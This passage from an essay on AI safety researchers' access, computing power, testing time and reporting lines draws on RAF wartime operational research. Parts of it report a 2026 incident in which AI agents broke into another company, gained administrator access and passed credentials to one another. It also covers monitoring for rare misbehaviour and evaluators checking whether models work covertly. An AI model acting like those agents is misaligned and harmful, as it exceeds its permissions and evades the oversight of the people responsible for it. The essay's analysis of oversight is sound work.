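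The assumption of equal use matters. If crews carried A on 20 attacks and B on 60, then A succeeded 10 per cent of the time and B under 7 per cent, exactly the advantage the department predicted. An analyst with only a list of successes cannot tell whether crews used the two weapons equally. He needs a record of every attack, and he should also check whether the better crews got the newer weapon. The Sortie Raid Report gave the number of operations each captain had flown, so analysts could allow for experience. Similarly, a list of the times a monitor caught a model misbehaving means little without the number of runs monitored and the tasks the model was doing.

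Safety researchers also have to interpret records in which nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs. The chance that a random sample of n transcripts contains at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 9.5 per cent for 1,000 transcripts and 95 per cent for about 30,000. A researcher who finds no failures in 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million runs would produce about 100 failures.

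Even 30,000 transcripts may be too few. If the reviewer recognises only half of the failures, the sample has to double. Failures can also cluster, as they did in July 2026 when agents passed credentials and methods to one another, so a large sample drawn from other projects might contain none. The researcher therefore needs to choose the sample, or at least know how someone else chose it. Since 30,000 transcripts are too many to read by hand, an automated classifier goes through them and people read the ones it flags. They also need to read some that it passed, to find out what it misses.

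### What companies allow

Two of the five developers in the Future of Life Institute's survey said they restrict access to the versions of their models that never refuse. Staff must apply with a legitimate research need, and the permission expires. One of the two also logs all staff prompts and model replies and keeps them for at least 30 days. OpenAI referred instead to its safety framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models at Critical, its highest level. The companies described their own practice, and a rule about legitimate need can be generous or strict depending on who judges the need.

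OpenAI also uses a practice called information tenting, under which employees can discuss or open only the projects they are cleared for. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* gives the example of o1, which staff could discuss only with others inside its tent. The story came from the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI tightened its controls faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. City A.M.'s *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed their work together. None of these accounts describes how tenting affects safety researchers. It need not hurt them if they join each tent at the start, but a researcher who gets clearance a week before launch has little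 time left to find problems and get them addressed.

Employees still learn much more than outsiders. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the outside safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. They equate that advantage to about two and a half months of foresight. They think the most important private knowledge is about how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong when they try, which is what a safety researcher most needs. Their figure is a guess by people outside the companies, though it is close to the median view of the company staff they asked. It also averages over many kinds of information, so it is little help in judging how bad it would be to miss one particular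 log.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only published commitments, and a company may do better in practice. But a researcher can hardly ask to attend the meeting where a decision is made if the company has not written down who makes it.

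More encouragingly, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it was putting safety and alignment work first as it moved research projects on Astra to better protected systems. New security rules after the Hugging Face attack had paused many of these projects until engineers could move them. OpenAI had also begun to page its safety teams, along with security and research staff, whenever its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, so safety researchers learn of such incidents without having to ask. If the staff who are paged cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

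### Security against access

The strongest reason to limit access is the risk of theft. Someone who steals a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. A version that never refuses is even more dangerous in a thief's hands because it has no safeguards to remove, but it is also one of the versions safety researchers most need.

Every person with access also gives an attacker another way in. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, and a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. The account is second-hand, but the risk is common in computer security. Models can now exploit stray permissions too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face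 breach* (2026) reports that during the July incident, agents got administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and to credentials for several internal systems. A researcher's standing permission to open everything would be valuable to such an agent.

Leaks are a separate problem, because an employee can remember a training method and take it to a rival even if the model weights are secure. Privacy is a third concern. A research purpose does not entitle anyone to browse transcripts, since customers' conversations include details of illnesses and family quarrels, and transcripts of internal use include colleagues' unfinished work.

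These are good reasons for limits, but limits also have drawbacks. H2S, a wartime airborne radar, displayed the ground on a screen. In the spring of 1943, crews using it failed to identify even Hamburg and Wilhelmshaven. One remedy was to photograph the screen over Germany and learn what each town looked like, but security rules forbade such photographs until the end of 1943. Bomber Command's section later built up a valuable collection of them and issued a folder on Berlin for planning and briefing raids. There may have been sound reasons for the ban, but it kept useful evidence from the analysts for most of a year in which crews were missing large cities.

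OpenAI faced the same conflict after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution because the model had just broken into another company, but it was also the model whose behaviour most needed explaining. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that three outside investigators later spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the incident.

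Companies can reduce the conflict by controlling how researchers see sensitive material rather than withholding it. For model weights, a secure room would work much as Blackett's arrangement did. Researchers would go there to work on machines with no outside connection, and could take away results but no files. The room needs enough chips for serious experiments, and it cannot stop researchers from remembering what they saw. For customers' conversations, software can search the full set, remove names and pass on only the relevant passages. Researchers would have to make a further request to see more.

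Logged access is the cheapest of these measures. Each permission covers one purpose and expires, which limits what an intruder can reach with one stolen password. The system also records who opened what, so the company can trace a leak. But the log also shows which researchers are looking into which managers' projects, so the security staff should keep it, and managers should see it only during a real investigation. Clear written rules protect researchers too, because anyone with wide access and vague rules is open to the accusation of mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers for such mishandling in October 2026.

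Some requests will still be refused, but a right of appeal would keep the manager whose project is under review from having the final say. The company would have to give its reason in writing, and someone outside the project would decide the appeal within a few days, since a launch date may be close. If the refusal stands, the researcher's report should list what the company withheld. In the invented case of Ruth, who tested a coding assistant, the chief executive would then have read on Thursday night that she had found no cheating but had not seen its training logs.

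## Computing power, staff and time for safety work

A researcher with the right to open every file may still lack the computing power, staff or time to learn much from them. Suppose that Ruth, who tested the coding assistant in the invented case, has found the forty runs in which it cheated, and engineers have retrained it. To check whether the cheating has stopped, she again needs about 30,000 runs if the failure is as rare as one in 10,000. If each run occupies one chip for an hour, the job takes 25 days on fifty chips and 30 hours on a thousand. If a classifier then flags one run in a hundred, one person needs two and a half weeks to read the 300 flagged runs at twenty minutes each. If Ruth has fifty chips, no colleagues and a launch on Friday, she can't finish in time and will have to guess whether the retraining worked.

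### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

The best-known promise of resources for safety research dates from 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The plan required a lot of compute, or computing power, because OpenAI meant to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align more capable systems. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught them. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

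Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Half a dozen people familiar with its work all told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to a fifth. The team got its computing power from the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips.

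Five sources supported Leike's complaint about resources and said that the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then never returned to work. Without him, nobody on the team had enough influence to win an argument over chips. Another source, however, said that the team had been short of resources from the start. In both accounts, the team had to ask for resources that OpenAI had publicly promised, and its success depended on the influence of the person asking.

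These people all spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or equity. People close to a disappointed team may also remember refused requests better than granted ones. But Leike had made the same complaint under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

After Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. In their joint reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about controlling future ones. That is a reasonable view of which research helps most, but OpenAI had promised the fifth of its computing power for work on controlling future models.

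### What 20 per cent could mean

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The announcement based the 20 per cent on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but did not say how much that was. Because the base was fixed, the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company bought more chips.

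The table assumes, for illustration, that total capacity triples each year. On the more generous reading, OpenAI reserves a fifth of its 2023 chips for safety for all four years. On the less generous reading, it reserves a fifth of the computing those chips can do in one year and spreads that over four years.

| Year of the pledge | Total capacity (2023 = 1) | Safety share if a fifth of the 2023 chips is reserved throughout | Safety share if a fifth of one year's use is spread over four years |
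|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Over the whole period, the promise amounts to 2 per cent of all available computing power on the generous reading and 0.5 per cent on the other. A casual reader could easily take it to mean a fifth of the total, which would be ten times the first amount and forty times the second. Slower growth would narrow the gap, but even if capacity only doubled each year, the reserved chips would make up only 2.5 per cent of the total by the fourth year.

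The promise is even easier to keep if OpenAI leaves most of the work until the end. With 27 times its 2023 capacity, OpenAI could meet its whole commitment on the generous reading by handing over all its chips for 11 days in the fourth year. On the other reading, it would need less than three days. So nobody could prove in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken its word, because it had until the summer of 2027 to catch up. The team still lost out, because researchers cannot plan large experiments around chips that may arrive in three years.

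The promise also changed as people repeated it. The South China Morning Post wrote in 2023 of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", though the four years were the period for using the computing power, not for securing it. In summer 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to research on AI safety. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), omitted the 2023 base and widened the purpose from superintelligence to safety in general.

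OpenAI's replies also stated the wider purpose. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the senators that the company would keep allocating 20 per cent to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to at least 20 per cent for safety efforts "across the entire company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces the post.

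Altman was partly right about what the company had said. In the original announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main bet and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But it also described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. If those efforts count towards the promised fifth of computing power, OpenAI could have met its target without giving the Superalignment team any more.

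### A promise that outsiders could check

The 2023 announcement left open most of what an outsider would need to know to check it.

| Term | The July 2023 pledge | A version that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Base | What OpenAI had "secured to date", with no figure | A stated number of chip-hours on a named type of chip, or a share of all use in each quarter |
| Period | Four years, with no yearly amounts | A minimum for every quarter |
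| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams | A list of the work that counts and the work that does not |
| Who allocates | Not stated; in practice, senior executives | The head of safety research, within the reserved amount |
| Who audits | Nobody named | An outside auditor who reads the usage records and publishes the result |
| After a breach | Nothing stated | Public notice, and repayment of the missing hours before the next large training run starts |

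The audit would be fairly easy because the software that allocates a company's chips ordinarily records who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. An auditor could add up the hours without learning what the experiments were about, but would have to look at some of the experiments to check that they were safety research. If the company falls short, it should promptly give the team the chip-hours it was denied, since a fine would not help a team that has missed its chance to study a model before launch.

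If safety research is guaranteed a share of the company's total computing use, its allocation grows with the company, but a small team may get more than it can use. Twenty-five people might struggle to use a fifth of a fleet of chips that had grown 27-fold, and leaving chips idle wastes money. The company could instead give safety researchers priority for the reserved hours and let other teams use whatever they don't book. The safety team would then get chips when it had an experiment ready, without having to persuade the managers of a competing project.

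### Closed teams and work spread across the company

By the end of May 2024, OpenAI had set up a new committee, led by board members including Altman, to oversee safety work, but the committee did not replace 25 researchers. When Miles Brundage left in October, he announced that OpenAI would move most of AGI Readiness, his advisory team, to other teams. He was arranging for some of its projects to go to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam had led since September.

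OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the company was integrating safety and mission work across its research and product operations. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models.

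These closures were not equally serious. Mission Alignment was small and promoted OpenAI's stated aim of AI that benefits everyone, which is a different job from testing a model for deception. Superalignment had been publicly promised computing power, and no later team seems to have had such a promise. Members of a closed team also don't necessarily stop their work. Kokotajlo's count, in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), covered people who left the company. Someone who moves to another team may continue the same research, but under a manager who has other uses for the chips.

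A transfer can also stop work entirely. The wartime RAF attached one analyst, G. M. Lawrence, to a transport group in South-east Asia. According to the Air Ministry, he returned to Britain just as his work was producing results, and operational research in the group stopped until a new section took it up.

Companies can reply that safety work spread across product teams may receive more resources than a separate team would. If capacity triples each year, a filter that uses 1 per cent of the company's computing power in the fourth year takes up more than the entire reserved fifth of the 2023 chips. Such a filter has to check every conversation, which no small research group could do on its own allocation. Engineers building a model can also correct a fault during training, whereas a separate team might only report it afterwards. Altman's company-wide figure of 20 per cent could therefore be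 true, and the work it covers quite useful.

A company-wide total for safety work includes a lot that the business would pay for anyway. A filter that stops a chatbot from embarrassing its owner protects sales, and training that makes a model more dependable makes it easier to sell. Neither does much to establish whether the next model will deceive its testers. No product budget covers that kind of research, and a product manager with a launch date is likely to postpone it. A company can spread most of its safety work across teams and still reserve chips for this research.

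Staff totals have the same weakness. In August 2026 Anthropic moved engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, which probably made its systems safer. But an engineer who prevents outages does a different job from one who studies whether a model is hiding something, and a total for "safety staff" could include both. Frontier developers do not routinely publish computing budgets or staff numbers broken down by purpose, so outsiders lack the figures to check Joe Benton's judgement that all these developers spend too little on safety.

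### Routine work and late reinforcements

A safety team can also grow while doing less research. In late 1940, as German night raids intensified, the scientists at Fighter Command began a nightly analysis of the defending fighters' sorties. They counted attempted interceptions, radar detections, sightings and combats, and sorted them by type of raid and state of the moon. Two government committees used the figures. From 1942 their section also compiled a monthly report on night patrols against enemy aircraft, until the command's records branch took it over at the end of 1944. The reports were useful and each made sense when it began, but the Air Ministry's historians thought that routine statistical work, including these reports, gradually eroded the qualities that had made the section good at research.

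Some of its most valuable work had needed hardly any resources. Shortly before France fell in 1940, the War Cabinet pressed Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, to send more squadrons there. He asked the scientists to calculate roughly how soon the command would cease to be an effective force if it kept losing aircraft at the current rate. The mathematics was very simple, and Dowding presumably used the result to support his refusal. He needed analysts who could put other work aside for an urgent question, which would have been harder if the section had been full of people compiling nightly returns.

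Other commands dealt with the problem better. Coastal Command passed routine figures to a separate statistical section, and Bomber Command had a small group process them on punched-card machines. An AI company can likewise automate the standard tests it runs before each launch and have engineers maintain them. Otherwise, a developer that releases models every few months can keep its whole safety team busy with the same tests and reports, leaving nobody free to ask whether the tests still measure anything.

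The section in the Middle East had too few people when it most needed them. It started work in Cairo in February 1942 with three scientists. Its head, J. C. Bower, drew up a programme within weeks and asked London for more staff. His request seemed reasonable, according to the Air Ministry, but adequate reinforcements did not arrive until 1943. In the meantime he recruited locally from RAF and Women's Auxiliary Air Force personnel. Malta's air commander wanted an analyst permanently on the island, but the section had nobody to send.

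The section reached its full strength of 25 officers in May 1943, six months after the British victory at El Alamein and just as the North African campaign was ending. It began analysing bomber operations only in late 1942. Around the end of that year it recommended trials of radar to track reconnaissance aircraft over the desert, but the enemy was by then in full retreat and the squadrons understandably lost interest. The historians called the late build-up a striking example of missed opportunities, because air operations had mattered most in the months before El Alamein.

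The section still did good work in 1942 despite its small size, especially on finding and attacking enemy ships. But scientists were scarce everywhere, and the Air Ministry could not supply more at short notice. An AI company that waits for a serious incident before it builds up a safety team will have the same problem. New researchers take months to hire and more months to learn the company's systems, and by then the company may have trained and released another model.

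### Time to test

Time before a launch is the hardest of these resources to replace. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) cites a Washington Post report that the company's safety team had sped through its tests of GPT-4o. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report based on eight people familiar with the matter. They said that staff and outside groups by then had only days to evaluate OpenAI's models, with fewer resources and less thorough procedures. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that the period was sometimes under a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One tester said that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model then under test as o3.

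Six months is a generous standard for testing time because GPT-4 was a large step from its predecessor. Later models arrive more often and sometimes differ less from the last one. Automated tests also finish sooner than they used to. A week may be plenty to rerun a standard set of tests on a slightly improved model.

Testers who have only one working week can report odd behaviour in a model but probably can't explain it. If an experiment takes three days to run and two to interpret, they finish a single round in that time, while testers with six months finish about 26. Extra chips let testers run more experiments side by side, but they can't design a follow-up to a strange result until they have that result.

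Early in the Second World War, Fighter Command's scientists insisted that every radar station stop for an hour's maintenance each day. They showed that preventing random breakdowns would more than make up for the gap this left in Britain's air defences. The case for a fixed testing period is similar, because a developer loses less by planning for a delay than by having to withdraw a model its customers already depend on.

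No frontier developer appears to have promised a fixed minimum number of days for safety testing before release. A company making such a promise would need to specify when the period starts. If it starts with an early version, most of the period can pass before testers see the model the company will release. It should start when testers receive that model, with its safeguards, and restart if further training changes how the model behaves. Minor updates could have a shorter period. The minimum should also apply before employees start using the model widely.

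## Whom safety researchers answer to and who employs them

A fixed testing period would give Ruth, the hypothetical tester of the coding assistant, time to finish her report, but she would still hand it to a manager whose yearly review depends on the launch date. That manager hears her findings before anyone senior does, sets her next task, and strongly influences her pay and whether she keeps her job. Companies usually give all three powers to one person, but they can divide them, and Ruth's protection depends on which ones they give to someone else.

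If the chief executive agrees to read a safety researcher's reports directly, her manager can no longer rewrite them, but he can still move her to another product before she opens the training logs. If the company also lets her choose her own tests, he can still give her a poor performance review, and she knows that while she is writing. If the company instead removes only his power over her pay and job, she can safely write whatever she finds, but he may never pass the report on.

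### From the researcher to the board

The table shows what happens to Ruth's finding, that the assistant cheated in forty runs, at two invented companies. In one, the safety team reports to the head of research, who also has to finish the model. In the other, the head of safety can go directly to the chief executive and a board committee.

| Who has the finding | Safety reports to the head of research | Safety has direct access |
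|---|---|---|
| Ruth's team leader | Can edit it or ask for more runs | Can edit it or ask for more runs |
| Head of safety | Summarises it for the head of research | Can send it to the chief executive and the committee the same day, or decide not to |
| Head of research | Can reclassify it, hold it for the next meeting or leave it out | Gets a copy and can attach a reply, but cannot hold it back |
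| Chief executive | Reads a line in the launch summary | Reads the finding and the reply |
| Board committee | Hears what the chief executive presents | Reads the same papers and can question the head of safety alone |

In the first company, the finding can disappear without anyone lying. Ruth describes all forty runs in detail. Her team leader shortens this to "some cheating on tests under certain conditions". The head of safety calls it a reliability issue with a fix under way, and the head of research lists no problems that would block the launch. Each manager could defend the change, since summaries have to be short and engineers are working on a fix.

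A shorter reporting line gives findings fewer chances to be softened before they reach the board. If four people each independently pass a finding on intact nine times in ten, it reaches the board intact 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). With one person in between, the figure is 90 per cent. But managers who share a launch date do not act independently, and they are all most likely to soften the worst findings. A short line also depends heavily on whoever is left in it. If a head of safety with direct access to the board passes on only 10 per cent of unwelcome findings, a separate route that works half the time would raise the share reaching the board to 55 per cent.

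### Junior in rank, with access to the commander

The head of a wartime operational research section in Britain reported directly to the commander-in-chief and could see him whenever he needed to. According to the RAF history, this access and the title of Scientific Adviser compensated for his rank. He normally held a scientific grade equivalent to wing commander, which made him technically junior to the heads of the air staff branches he advised. Most of the scientists still thought they should have the same rank as their counterparts on the staff, but the section heads were promoted only in the last stage of the war.

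The commander had only partial power over the scientists' careers. At home they remained civilians, and R. S. Capon, an official at the Ministry of Aircraft Production, helped to recruit them. A commander could presumably have had an unwelcome scientist sent away, but he would not have decided what the man did next. This gives some support to the common but disputed view that civilian status kept the scientists impartial. Overseas, the scientists wore uniform and had to observe military discipline, and those who didn't know the etiquette were likely to annoy the officers.

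To stay impartial, the sections also had to keep some distance from the laboratories. The Telecommunications Research Establishment developed radar equipment for the RAF, and the sections tended to become what the historians called a "sales agency" for its devices. The sections resisted this and sometimes argued with the laboratory about its equipment. A safety researcher who invented one of the company's monitoring tools has a similar conflict when she has to judge whether it works.

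### Dickins and Harris

Basil Dickins of Bomber Command had every advantage this arrangement offered. He was an able scientist who had worked before the war on the Biggin Hill experiments, which developed the interception methods Fighter Command used in the Battle of Britain. He advised Sir Arthur Harris throughout Harris's time as commander-in-chief, while staff officers rarely stayed longer than a year. The official historians wrote that Harris drew heavily on his scientists' advice.

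Freeman Dyson remembered it very differently. In Web of Stories' *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, recorded in June 1998, he called Dickins "spineless" and said he was useless because he refused to tell Harris anything unwelcome. He also said that neither Blackett nor anyone of his quality ever visited the section. The scientists in the navy and Coastal Command were highly critical of the bombing, and Dyson believed that Bomber Command's secrecy was aimed more at people like Blackett than at the Germans.

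Dyson was speaking more than fifty years later about a chief he plainly despised. He was at most 21 when the war in Europe ended, and he worked on bomber losses under another scientist, Reuben Smeed, so he probably saw little of the exchanges between Dickins and Harris. He did know what his own group had found and whether those findings changed anything. His claim is also absolute, so a single memorandum in which Dickins told Harris that a major policy was failing would disprove it.

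The official account has weaknesses too. The Air Ministry published it in 1963, when both men were alive, and part of its evidence that the sections were valuable is praise from the commanders they served. Dickins's long service gave the section continuity, as the historians said, but an adviser who never annoyed his chief would have lasted just as long, so his length of service does not show that he gave candid advice.

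Both accounts may be largely true. The historians placed Dickins among the practical men who could advise officers on day-to-day problems. Harris could have relied on such advice every week, on how to find a target or lose fewer aircraft, without ever hearing that the bombing was achieving less than he claimed. This seems the most likely reading, and it fits the fact that Blackett's case for moving bombers to the Bay of Biscay, a question of policy, failed.

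If so, direct access gave Harris a scientist to consult but did not make either man raise a subject both preferred to avoid. It also left the junior analysts with no other way to reach Harris. A company can reduce this risk by sending each serious finding to the chief executive and, on the same day, to a second reader whose job the chief executive does not control, so that the chief executive cannot ignore it privately.

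In the summer of 1941, before Arthur Harris took command of Bomber Command, statisticians checked its crews' claims against photographs of night raids. They worked for Lord Cherwell, the Prime Minister's personal adviser, and nobody at Bomber Command could promote or dismiss them.

### Reporting lines at three developers

OpenAI put its internal safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group and that its leadership rotated every year. Under the safety framework OpenAI published that April, the group advises the company's leaders, who make decisions under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. Findings therefore have a formal route to the board. Rotation brings in fresh judgement, but a chair with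 a one-year term may soon be working for a manager whose project she has just criticised.

OpenAI has often changed its Head of Preparedness, who covers catastrophic risks. It moved Aleksander Mądry to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team, and OpenAI spread the work across several teams. In December 2025 it was advertising for a new head to run its preparedness framework. Candela wrote happily about his move, and nothing suggests that anyone punished him. But access to the chief executive is less useful to a new head who hasn't yet earned his trust.

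OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, learned of his dismissal in a meeting with the company's head of safety, according to The Indian Express. The three wrote to the board, its Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's research leaders responded publicly and stood by the decision, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The board may have looked into the matter privately. But an employee watching this would conclude that research managers could end a safety researcher's job, and that the board would hear the researcher's side afterwards.

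Anthropic's safety framework created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who sees that the company follows the framework. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the role in 2024. He had the seniority that wartime section heads lacked, but he also helped to lead the research that produced the models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above the executives. Its trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. If somebody sends the trustees the safety researchers' findings, they could in principle be the second reader that Bomber Command lacked under Harris.

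Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and a separate Responsibility and Safety Council. Because DeepMind belongs to Google, a finding must pass through more layers of management before it reaches a company board, and the directors of Google's parent, Alphabet, also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that DeepMind's council and Anthropic's Trust could each receive a full report from outside reviewers on whether the company keeps to its framework.

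All these bodies widen the group that can hear a finding. None of the three companies appears to have promised publicly that its board must approve the dismissal of its head of safety. Banks have had comparable guidance since 2015, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, advised that a bank's board or its risk committee should approve any decision to dismiss the chief risk officer. AI companies could easily adopt a similar rule. It would protect the head of safety, who might then feel freer to protect the other safety researchers.

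### Six days inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with staff-like access but is paid by an outside body. The developer can end the arrangement, but it cannot cut the evaluator's pay or block a promotion. Employees may also tell an outsider about problems they have not shared with senior management. Homewood and colleagues cite earlier auditing research suggesting that this sometimes happens, though they warn that other employees will censor themselves.

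The investigation of the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026 was a short trial of outside access. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it or worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how OpenAI was running its own inquiry.

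OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, at the end of July. It gave them the agents' message board, which had about 1.2 million entries, and about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drafted a report and pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and had spoken in some depth to nine researchers. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, their report would have been based on about a fifth of those transcripts.

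The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Many transcripts were far too long to read in the time available, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also been involved in the incident. The investigators saw no sign of deception in its analysis but could not rule it out.

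OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

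### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Amodei said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have employees watch them work. Employees would be unlikely to raise a complaint with an evaluator while a colleague was watching.

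Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its talks, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential details, not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic's eventual agreement with METR fulfilled much of the promise. From 15 October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly if it disagrees with a redaction. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

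OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The biological and chemical chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
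| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it meets |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
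| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal computations during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR sets its own priorities within its one training run. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Requiring confirmation or other proof is a reasonable guard against gossip, but the requirement also applies to a researcher's warning.

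OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised the assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Zvi welcomed the projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and that the assessors cannot read its internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors as well. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support most of the magazine's criticism. They provide much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised, even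 if the projects are worth doing.

### Goodwill, loyalty and local knowledge

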